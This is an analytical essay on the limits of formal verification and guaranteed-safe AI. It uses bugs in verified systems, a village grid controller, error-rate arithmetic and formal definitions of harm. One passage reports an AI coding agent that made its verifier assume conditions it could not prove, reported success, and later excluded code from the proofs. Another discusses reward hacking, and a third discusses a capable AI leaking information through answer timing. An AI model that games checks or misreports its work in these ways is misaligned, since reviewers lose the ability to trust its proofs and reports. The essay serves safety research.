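Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in Verdi and two similar research systems, IronFleet and Chapar. They found 16, but none were in the verified protocols, which are the rules the servers use to coordinate. Bug reports from one year for four unverified products included 12 protocol faults. Those products are far larger and have many more users, so the counts don't give comparable rates, but finding no protocol faults in a deliberate search is still impressive.

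Eleven of the 16 faults were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of these could make servers crash or hang. In each case, the verified code relied on an assumption that was false. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In Jackson's terms, this is a false environment assertion, and a network engineer could have caught it without reading any proof.

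Three faults were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools reported that a program had passed if the prover crashed while checking it.

The other two were in specifications. One of Chapar's example programs contained a vacuous check. After finding that a post said "Uploaded", the program checked that the post wasn't empty, when it should have checked the photo. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the server's protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not understand the correctness property to include exactly-once execution. Both sides read the specification correctly but disagreed about what it should require.

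CompCert's record is similar. In 2011, a team tested 11 C compilers by comparing their results on random programs. Fonseca and colleagues report that this found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong code and came from a part that its developers had not verified. Two others came from its description of a processor, which omitted that a certain instruction has only 16 bits for a number. As a result, CompCert produced the number −44,432, which doesn't fit. The team found no bugs in CompCert's verified stages that rewrite programs to make them faster, but found some in the corresponding stages of every other compiler.

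Users can also apply a correct theorem to something it doesn't cover. CompCert 2.4 miscompiled a small program split across two files, and the program printed 2 instead of 0. Its theorem at that time covered only programs compiled as a whole, but programmers routinely compile files separately and then link them.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A later post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), counts 16 across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms as well as bugs in unverified wrappers. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also describes gaps between the source code and the translated version that the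 proofs are about.

Cryspen, the developer of libcrux, doesn't claim to have verified all of it. Its *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that each package's documentation lists the modules and properties that have proofs. Kobeissi's complaint is about what happens when developers don't make clear which parts are verified. The list is useful to an expert who looks it up, but a user who sees only the words "formally verified" has no reason to check it.

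These counts don't measure how often specifications are wrong, because nobody knows how many faults remain and the investigators chose where to look. But they suggest that reviewers should spend at least as much time on the boundaries of what the proof covers as on its main requirement.

### Verified software written by AI

The Lean architect de Moura presents lean-zip, an AI-made Lean version of the data-compression program zlib. Lean-zip passed its test suite and came with a proof. One of the main theorems says that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. This requirement is weak on its own, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The test suite gives some protection against such a program.

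In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had an AI agent search the code for bugs using over 105 million automatically generated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. It also found that the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs, would crash on a 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes. Tests like these detect crashes and memory errors, so they give little information about whether the theorems specify the right behavior.

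Philipp's experiment is more revealing about specifications. AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software, and a verifier proved 49,280 conditions about it. For most modules, the proofs showed only that the code would not fail while running, for example by reading past the end of an array, not that it computed the right result. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the standard derives each key from a sequence of four values. The agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded, and so did the opening exchange between the two computers, because it depended on only one of the swapped values. The error appeared when the widely used program OpenSSH could not interpret the first encrypted packet.

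In another module, the agent encoded two bits per number, which is correct for the smallest version of the encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded again, and the official test cases for the smallest version passed. Test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In both examples the specification was incomplete, and the correction came from something the agent had not written. An agent that writes the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both.

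Agents can also reduce what has to be proved. When Philipp's agent could not prove some conditions, it set the verifier to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade the practice. The agent later excluded whole sections of code from the proof. A reviewer of AI-written software therefore has to look for added assumptions and code left out of the proof, as well as misstated requirements.

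Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, responds with stricter controls. Agents write all the code and proofs, a human reviews the specifications, and the system blocks the agents from editing them afterward. Each product comes with a list of what users must still trust. The project found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that search for proofs automatically. But the controls protect whatever specifications the human approved, and Philipp acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen."

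Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a serious bug in Lean itself that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear as checked in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. A single patch fixes the bug for every Lean user, but reviewers have to find wrong specifications project by project.

### Galois's case that most software has no specification

These reviewers all had a specification to read. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by the formal methods company Galois, argues that for most software nobody could write a precise and coherent one. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data)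 and microkernels fit this description and have been verified successfully, but Galois calls such systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

Galois considers expense the only obstacle to verifying systems in the niche. According to Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, each verified component of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, needs many years of work by PhD students. AI may reduce this work, and Galois' *High Voltage* project aims to cut the verification of old C code from person-years to person-days. Outside the niche, faster proofs don't help if clients cannot say what they want. Galois reports that when clients are asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

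The essay's main example is the PDF file format, which has a well-maintained standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but it neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do. Users blame the software when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. For most files in a large collection, Galois could not say whether they were good or bad.

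This is strong evidence that a standard and a large user base are not enough. It also suggests the firewall is a fortunate choice, because a link between two known machines with a short list of commands has most of the features Galois asks for, while a firewall that had to inspect every PDF attachment would not.

### Existing programs and standards as specifications

Galois's argument is weaker where an existing program already gives an answer for every input. A company translating an old C program into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, can require the new program to give the same output as the old one for every input, without anyone writing down what the program is for. In CompCert's theorem, the source program likewise serves as the specification of the compiled one, so one theorem can cover programs whose purpose CompCert's developers never knew. Developers also had older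 programs to compare against for lean-zip and for Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, which Lean describes as rewritten in Rust.

The reviewer has less to do but must still decide what counts as the same output, for instance whether it includes error messages and response times. The requirement must also make an exception wherever the old program has a memory error, since the translation shouldn't reproduce it, and someone must decide what the new program should do instead. Other mistakes in the old program will carry over to the new one, and the proof of equivalence will still be valid. Galois lists "the system itself" among the informal specifications of old software, and notes that any change counts as a violation under that specification.

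A shared standard works best when disagreements between programs have immediate consequences. If two SSH programs derive different keys, they cannot communicate, so their developers soon notice. PDF developers, by contrast, have an incentive to tolerate mistakes because doing so pleases users. This may explain why OpenSSH could expose the swapped values in Philipp's software, while comparing two PDF readers often shows only that they differ.

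Engineers can also specify only one part of a system. Panchekha describes a project at the University of Washington to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine for cancer patients. Nobody knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but engineers can prove that the beam turns on and off when it should. A clinician still has to say when that is. For a new kind of treatment, or a new controller for the village, engineers can't get the answer from an older program.

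## Reviewing models of the physical world

An engineer can understand every line of a model of the village grid and still not know whether it is right. According to one line, for example, the battery returns at least 90% of the energy it stores. This is plausible, but only measurements of that battery can confirm it. The engineer also has to know under what conditions the figure holds, since a battery that returns 90% in summer may return less in the cold. And someone has to think of what the model leaves out, such as an electric bus that will start charging from the same cable next year.

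When Philipp's AI-written software derived the wrong key, OpenSSH exposed the mistake at the first encrypted packet. A mistake about the battery could go unnoticed for much longer, because the cable may not come near its limit until a cold evening in January.

### What a grid engineer audits

An audit of the village's world model, W, has to cover five things:

| Part of W | What the engineer can read | What the text cannot settle |
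|---|---|---|
| State variables | W tracks the battery's charge, the solar output, household demand and which cars are plugged in | Whether anything else matters, such as the battery's temperature |
| Dynamics | A charger switches off within two seconds of a command | Whether real chargers do so over a poor mobile connection |
| Parameter ranges | The battery can deliver 180 to 200 kilowatts | Whether it still can after five years of use |
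| Disturbances | All the cars may arrive in the same minute | What else could happen, such as every appliance restarting after a power cut |
| Range of validity | W applies while the voltage is within 10% of normal | What the equipment does when the voltage is outside that range |

Parameter ranges are the easiest to check, because the engineer can compare them with data sheets and meter records, but an error in one can still matter a great deal. Suppose the households and chargers together draw 1,180 kilowatts and the controller relies on 200 from the battery, so the cable carries 980. If the battery has aged and delivers only 170, the cable carries 1,010 and is overloaded, even if every other line of W is correct.

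A missing state variable is harder to notice because no line in the model refers to it. The range of validity is also easy to overlook, because W may be accurate on every ordinary day and wrong during a fault. For example, when the voltage drops sharply, some solar panels disconnect to avoid damage, and the village suddenly draws more power through the cable. One engineer is unlikely to know all of this. The battery's manufacturer, the network operator and the company that runs the chargers each know part of it.

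### How the western US grid model failed in 1996

On 10 August 1996, an outage in western North America left more than seven million people without power. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal power agency, then tried to reproduce it in a simulation. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reports that they started with the region's standard database of models and the actual sequence of events. The simulation did not match the recordings, and it came close only after they made several additions to the models and changes to the data. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), BPA discovered that its models couldn't predict the voltage changes that led to the blackout.

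Small errors can have large effects in such a system. During the disturbance, power swung back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds. If the grid's equipment damps such swings by 2% a second, they shrink to about 30% of their original size within a minute, but if it amplifies them by 2% a second, they more than triple. Two models could differ only in this number, and both would look reasonable to a reviewer.

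This is strong evidence against relying on reading alone. The physics of electricity grids was well understood, and the database was the standard one. The operators could have had a valid proof about a controller relative to that database and still learned little from it about the real grid.

The failure is weaker evidence about current practice, because it changed how engineers validate models. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which coordinates the region's grid, introduced performance tests for power plants, with mandatory updates every five years, and engineers use the results to validate models. They can also compare a model with small disturbances instead of waiting for a blackout, using synchrophasors, which are measurements of voltage and current that instruments across the grid take many times a second against a common clock.

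Routine comparisons also find more mundane errors. In 2013, a working group at WECC compared its planning model with measurements from the utilities' control systems and found wrong settings for many transformers at wind farms in the Pacific Northwest. The model fixed their tap ratio, which adjusts a transformer's output voltage, at 1.0. Because that is an ordinary value, someone who only read the model would have had no reason to question it. The group also built spreadsheets that utilities can link to their measurement archives, so that others can repeat the comparison.

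This work needs people as well as instruments. PNNL, a US national laboratory, doubted in its review of outages that voluntary reliability organisations could sustain their efforts while relying on utility employees for most of the technical work.

A good match with past events is also limited evidence that a model is accurate. The corrected model matched the 1996 recordings because Kosterev and colleagues changed it until it did. Other changes might have produced an equally good match but different predictions for the next disturbance. An auditor should ask whether a model has predicted events that its developers did not use to build or adjust it.

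### Asking the reviewer to vouch for less

Designers can make the audit easier by having W predict less. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a prediction can be accurate without being exact, and a safety proof mainly needs accuracy. A W built from such predictions is called an overapproximation.

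In the village, W needs an upper limit on how much power the households draw, excluding their cars. An engineer may not be able to predict demand at six o'clock next Tuesday, but may be willing to state that it never exceeds 400 kilowatts. That limit leaves 600 kilowatts, ignoring the battery and solar panels, which is enough for 85 chargers at once. If metered demand has never exceeded 250 kilowatts, using that figure as the limit allows 107 chargers, but the engineer then has to vouch for a riskier claim.

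An engineer who wanted to be certain could assume that each of 150 homes may draw 14 kilowatts, roughly what a 60-amp main fuse allows. The total is 2,100 kilowatts, more than twice the cable's limit, even with every charger off, so no controller can satisfy the safety specification in this world model. Real networks work because households don't all peak at the same time, and engineers size cables accordingly. Even with overapproximation, somebody therefore has to judge how far below 2,100 kilowatts the assumed maximum for total household demand can safely be.

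Nondeterminism helps in a similar way where nobody has good statistics. If W lets every car arrive at any minute, the reviewer doesn't have to defend a probability for each arrival. But the controller must always be ready for the worst combination, with every car arriving as a cloud covers the roofs and the battery runs low, so it will hold power in reserve even on evenings when most cars are away. Engineers can reduce this waste by assuming that at most 40 cars arrive in any minute, but the reviewer has to audit that assumption. Nondeterminism covers only what W represents, so leaving arrival times open doesn't help if a household replaces its 7-kilowatt charger with a 22-kilowatt one.

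The post also describes Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. Contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can support good performance, but not that reviewers can establish safe limits, because, as the post acknowledges, the approximation has no certified error bound.

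A backup controller can recover some of the lost performance. In Dalrymple's design, the backup performs the task less well than the main controller but has stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. In one version described in the post, the verifier only has to show that, over the next few steps, the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than that the main controller will keep the system safe all day.

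In the village, the backup might switch off every charger. W then has to be accurate about only a few facts over a short period, so it is much easier to audit. One of those facts is that the chargers respond to commands, so a faulty software update could make both controllers fail at once.

### How often the model may be wrong

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, ε is the highest probability that the world model W is wrong at any one step. A guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the proof applies as long as W is right at every step.

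With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for a day was 99.86%. If the controller acts every second, a day has 86,400 steps, and the same ε gives about 92%. When ε is small, the guarantee over n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is close to e^(−nε), so it depends on nε, which is roughly the number of errors expected over the period. A year has 31,536,000 one-second steps, so to guarantee 99.9% over a year, nε must be about 0.001, which makes ε about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

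| ε per second | Average time between errors in W | Guarantee for a day | Guarantee for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 12 days | 92% | Practically 0% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 32 years | 99.99% | 97% |
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 1,000 years | 99.9997% | 99.9% |

The formula treats every error in W as if it could cause a failure, so a guarantee of practically 0% doesn't mean that the cable will overload. Most errors are harmless, such as a slightly wrong solar forecast on a mild afternoon. Engineers could claim a stronger guarantee by counting only the dangerous errors, but they would need to know which those are.

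Renewing the guarantee daily is useful if engineers use each day's measurements to correct W, or if the system switches to its backup when the measurements don't match W. Renewal alone doesn't help, because if each day's guarantee is 92%, the guarantee for 365 days in a row is still practically zero.

A long record without errors is the obvious evidence for a small ε. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of N correct steps in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε. To be 95% confident that ε is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, engineers would need about 10¹¹ seconds without an error, which is more than 3,000 years. Observing 3,000 villages for a year would be equivalent only if the villages are alike and their errors are independent. A faulty update that reaches every charger on the same night would violate independence.

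Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this kind of inference with an example about driving. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. This is fairly weak evidence, since a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. They also warn that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles, which would invalidate the result. Households might likewise change when they plug in their cars once they learn how the controller chooses between them.

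Engineers can also calculate a small probability from the failure rates of a system's parts. If two switches each fail to disconnect a charger once in a million attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a trillion attempts. But if a shared cause, such as a flood, disables both once in 100 million attempts, they fail together about that often. Dalrymple and colleagues state the independence assumption when they describe this method. A reviewer has to check the assumption by looking for shared causes, which will not appear in either switch's test record.

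Overapproximation makes ε easier to test. If W puts household demand below 400 kilowatts, a reading of 410 shows that W is wrong. One reading rarely proves anything when W gives only a probability for each level of demand. A wider range also makes errors less likely, but it has the drawback already described.

An omission in W can cause errors only under certain conditions, rather than at a steady rate. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that W omits something that will show up in the first hard winter, their guarantee for the year cannot exceed 99%, however much mild weather they have recorded. An ε of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ may be defensible for a simple, well-tested component, but the engineers could not feasibly observe the whole village for long enough to establish it there.

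### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, whose critique the post quotes, argues that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He says that chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and that engineers rarely have good enough data on a system's starting conditions. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose developers verified that its software would run correctly but had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars.

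Dickson's objection is right about practice even if the underlying physics is settled. One reply is that physicists already have laws that account very accurately for everything in ordinary conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues say there is good reason to consider the best current theories completely accurate in certain domains. But nobody audits a battery by calculating the behaviour of its particles. Engineers use approximations specific to their field, often with constants taken from experiments, and the reviewer has to judge those approximations.

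A proof doesn't always need a detailed simulation or exact starting data. Take a weight on a spring, with mass m, stiffness k, speed v and displacement x. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can't exceed √(2E/k) at any future time. Calculating this limit requires only an upper limit on E, not the exact starting position and speed. Friction reduces E, so the limit still holds. If something keeps pushing the weight, E can grow and the limit can fail. A proof that assumed the swings in the western grid could not gain energy would have failed in the same way in 1996, because they did gain energy.

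The post similarly argues that a model doesn't need complete data about starting conditions if it allows a range of possibilities. Dalrymple's first thesis also called for guarantees that hold for every plausible starting condition. Whether this is useful depends on how quickly the range widens. If an uncertainty of 1 kilowatt doubles every hour, it reaches 1,024 kilowatts after ten hours, more than the cable's capacity. W then has to allow so many possibilities that the verifier can't prove anything useful.

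Dickson doubts that anyone can model whether a given DNA sequence would harm people, because no computer can simulate the human body in enough detail. Proponents can reply by proving something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and no model of the body, but biologists must decide what belongs on the list, and it won't protect anyone from pathogens they don't know about. Dickson's objection still applies to another of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI system for medical diagnosis whose world model would describe human physiology and disease.

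Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not a very convincing argument that people could review those models, because an AI system could have an accurate model that no person can read. The system also needs to predict only the outcome of its own plan, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

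Dalrymple's criteria for early applications agree with part of Dickson's case. He wanted problems to be "known in principle", with scientific consensus and easy measurement, and "predictable in principle", so that small differences in the starting conditions would not swamp the predictions. He also preferred problems that came in several sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and that already had some predictor or controller for comparison. Both preferences would help reviewers, who could test W on small cases where they already know the answer.

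Some of his candidates fit the criteria poorly. The list included weather prediction, which is a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions, and infectious disease, which depends on how people behave. Its successor, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, still lists cyber-physical control and scientific modelling as possible applications, alongside software verification and hardware security. Electricity grids fit much better, but they were already "known in principle" in 1996. The criteria make a good audit possible but don't ensure that anyone will carry it out.

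### World models that machines learn

A neural network can also learn a world model from measurements. This saves engineers from writing the model, but it removes much of what they would audit. Many learned models compress their observations into lists of numbers that don't correspond to physical parts such as a battery or a cable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that such a model may lose information about hazards or make that information hard to audit. They add that a physics-based simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises.

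Wang and colleagues also stress that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because a planner may favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model of the village is right about 999 of 1,000 charging plans but wrongly predicts that the other one won't overload the cable. The model would be about 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen plans. A controller that looks for the plan that charges the most cars will probably choose the bad plan, because that plan charges more cars than the cable can support. An ε measured under an old controller may therefore be far too low for a new one.

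*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents check their world models continually as they learn. In its example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

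Researchers can already learn world models with a measurable error, and some methods accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model that fits the data. According to Delgrange, however, these methods need extensive data and don't scale to general settings. Other methods that verify during training need an accurate model of the safety-relevant environment or complete knowledge of its dynamics, or they don't scale. Current estimates of a learned model's error are often valid only if the data keep coming from the same conditions, and those conditions change when a robot changes its route. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the complete system.

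*World Models in Pieces* (2026) takes a more limited approach, offering a method for identifying the transitions (steps from one state to the next) on which an agent's world model is reliable. The method is deliberately conservative, and so far the analysis covers only agents that always choose the same action in the same situation. According to the paper, the method also doesn't apply in a completely unknown world without further assumptions.

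Even so, this could give reviewers an explicit range of validity, which learned models usually lack. A grid engineer could compare the certified transitions with the conditions that matter most in the village, such as a cold evening when every car is plugged in and the battery is nearly empty. If those conditions are missing, engineers can create them in a controlled test or restrict the controller to the conditions the certificate covers.

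## Reviewing specifications of agent behaviour and harm

No instrument measures harm the way a meter measures the energy a battery returns. Before anyone can formalise "the controller must not harm anyone", people have to choose what counts as harm. A resident who finds her car uncharged in the morning may lose a day's pay, and her neighbours may disagree about whether the controller harmed her or only inconvenienced her. Someone then has to translate their answer into a formula. Checking whether a given evening satisfies that formula also requires modelling facts that the meters don't record, such as which homes contain medical equipment.

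Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about edge cases.

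"Honest" is hard to specify for similar reasons. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will understand. If a charger works on 60% of cold nights, is it honest to tell a customer that it "usually" works in the cold? "Within authorised scope" depends on what somebody meant to permit. An operator who tells an AI agent to sort out the chargers on Mill Lane may never have considered whether it may restart a resident's router. The resident also has a say in that. An engineer can explain what would follow from each answer to these questions but has no special right to choose one.

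### A bound on harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the original version of Dalrymple's thesis, gives an example of a formal specification of harm. In slightly simplified notation, it requires that

P(for some person v: Harmed(v) under AIController, and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴

For each way the unknowns could turn out, such as a particular storm and set of arriving cars, the verifier compares what happens to each person if the controller acts with what happens if the AI does nothing. The probability that the controller harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine must be below one in 10,000.

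The formula is short, but a reviewer should notice two omissions. It doesn't specify a time period. If the limit applies to each day separately and the days are independent, the risk over a year can reach 3.6%. It also covers only whether *some* person is harmed, so it doesn't distinguish a day on which the controller harms one person from a day on which it harms 300.

Suppose a resident of the village depends on a home ventilator without a backup battery. At 6 pm, the controller cuts power to her home to leave more for the cars, and she dies. Five minutes later, a storm brings down the line that feeds the village. If the AI had done nothing, the blackout would have stopped the ventilator at 6.05 and she would have died anyway. She therefore counts as harmed in both cases, and her death doesn't count against the controller. But most people would say the controller killed her. Engineers could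 make Harmed depend on the time of death, but then someone has to decide how much earlier a harm must come before it counts.

On another evening, all 150 cars are charging and the cable is about to overload. The battery could cover the excess, but the controller leaves it idle and the village loses power. Doing nothing would have had the same result, so the formula again counts no harm. The specification is vacuous, because a controller that never does anything is identical to the do-nothing case it is compared with and so satisfies the formula in every world model.

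The formula is also weakest when the village most needs a good controller. If doing nothing on a cold evening would cause a blackout, the controller can cut off anyone the blackout would have harmed, and the formula will count none of this as harm.

The formula limits the harm that the AI adds, which is sensible if the AI is an optional addition to a grid that people already run safely. Engineers can write a separate requirement to maintain the power supply. The thesis also offers the formula only as an example, and in a later version Dalrymple referred readers to work on quantifying harm by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues. Ammann still used a do-nothing comparison as her example in 2026. Once an AI runs the grid, though, a reviewer has to establish what "DoNothing" means. It could mean that the chargers run freely, or that the previous controller or a human operator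 takes over, and each meaning gives a different specification.

### Harm as an outcome below a default

Halpern's definition avoids the wrong answer about the ventilator. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which represents how good it is for the person. They also set a default utility, which roughly represents what the person could expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

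- The outcome's utility is below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An action causes an outcome if the outcome changes when we change the action and hold some other facts as they actually were. That evening, the storm did not stop the ventilator, because the ventilator had already stopped. If we remove the controller's cut but still hold fixed that the storm did not stop the ventilator, it keeps running and the resident lives. The cut therefore caused her death, and if the default is that she stays alive, the controller harmed her. The paper applies the same reasoning to a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it.

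This works only if the model represents how the ventilator stopped. A simpler model might state only that it stops if the controller cuts the power or the storm brings down the line. In that model, holding a fact fixed would not save the resident, so the cut alone no longer counts as a cause. Beckers and colleagues accept that people may dispute such modelling choices, but reply that they need an explicit model to have the dispute at all. That is fair, but it means that nobody can approve the definition of harm without also reading the world model.

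In the idle battery case, the controller's inaction clearly caused the blackout, so whether it harmed residents depends on the default. It harmed them if they were entitled to reliable power, but only failed to help them if it was an experiment nobody relied on. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same, but the defaults differ, so only the American waiter is harmed. They give no general method for choosing the default and consider this flexibility a strength. The flexibility does help reviewers by reducing a vague dispute about harm to a dispute about one number, though engineering expertise won't settle what that number should be.

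Whether an action is classified as harmful, and how, also depends on the alternatives considered. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car and injure him more severely. Under the paper's definition, an action is "strictly" harmful only if the alternative wouldn't have left the person even worse off. If the car could only steer or carry on, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, and with that third option the harm is strict. Similarly, when a controller cuts off a street to save the rest of the village, a reviewer should check whether the alternatives include switching off chargers instead of homes.

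Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a definition closer to ARIA's formula. They compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default *action*, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical policy. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients and has two possible treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, analyse the same example and get different numbers:

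| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues count patients who die but would have survived without treatment. Beckers and colleagues also count patients who die under Treatment 1 but would have survived under Treatment 2, which puts the harm from Treatment 1 at 20% × 80% = 16%. They object to the first definition because, if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The idle controller passes ARIA's formula for the same reason. Treatment 1 is preferable under both definitions, and doctors prefer it too, but it would meet a specification that allowed harm to at most 5% of patients only under the first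 definition.

A clinical trial can't confirm these percentages either. It can show that 20% of patients die under Treatment 2 and 50% die untreated, but no patient is in both groups. The share of patients harmed, in Richens and colleagues' sense, could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if everyone the treatment kills would have died anyway, to 20%, if they would all have survived. The figure of 10% rests on the assumption that the two outcomes are independent. Richens and colleagues stress that statistics on outcomes can't identify harm without a causal model.

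This weakens the main remedy for errors in grid models, which was to compare them with measurements. Engineers can check every night whether W correctly predicted what happened under the controller, but they can't observe what would have happened that night if the controller had done nothing. A large error in that half of the formula could therefore persist for years.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

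Engineers can avoid defining harm by using a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Suppose the village's past power cuts either lasted a few seconds and harmed no one, or lasted several hours and harmed people. The rule "no home loses power for more than ten minutes at a time" would have separated every harmful cut from the harmless ones.

A controller that tries to charge as many cars as possible might then cut a home's power for nine minutes, restore it for one, and repeat. The home would have no power for 54 minutes of every hour, but the controller would never break the rule. A reviewer who tested the rule against the village's records would have found nothing wrong, because no previous operator had reason to cut power this way.

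This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a closely related problem, "reward hacking", in which a clever, easy solution formally maximises the designer's objective but perverts its intent. The paper treats this as one way a formal objective can be wrong even if the system learns it perfectly. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. A specification that was adequate for one controller may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, even if nothing else in the village has changed.

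Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring that a system can fully satisfy its safety specification, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. A controller that has reached the required risk level gets no reward for reducing the measured risk again. But the controller in the example was optimising car charging rather than reducing power cuts, and the ten-minute rule constrained it. Reviewers should therefore ask what the system could gain by getting close to each limit.

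Learning the specification from people's judgements doesn't remove the problem. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most kinds of data fit several different reward functions, even with unlimited data, and the learned function is usually not interpretable. Reviewers would have even less to read. Another approach is a conservative rule, for example that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. That might suit a system that only answers questions, but not a grid controller, which has to influence the outside world to do its job.

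### Can a world model cover human psychology?

In her reply to critics of guaranteed-safe AI, Ammann wrote that the approach is meant for systems so capable that direct contact with them may be unsafe, because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter suspected that the proposal amounted to not building such systems, or to using them only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers, and asked what fraction of economically valuable work the second option would leave.

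Another reader sketched an answer based on Ammann's post. The world model could assume that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Ammann had suggested requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would communicate at most one bit of its own choosing per use, and people would use it fewer than N times. But the reader noted that the AI could send extra information through the timing of its answers, that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits in a year, and that nobody knows a safe value for N.

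The first part of this answer is promising because a verifier can check that a solution is unique, and a reviewer can understand that requirement without a theory of the mind. The assumption about N is much weaker because it limits how many messages the AI can choose between but gives no information about how any of them would affect the reader.

Few practical tasks have a unique answer, either. If the village's 150 chargers draw 1,050 kilowatts, the controller can bring the load below 1,000 by switching off any eight of them, and there are more than 5 trillion ways to choose eight. Engineers could make the answer unique by always switching off the eight lowest-numbered chargers, but then the same households would go without charging every time. Ammann also allows a looser version that limits the information in the AI's choice without requiring a unique answer, but this again raises the question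 of how much information is safe.

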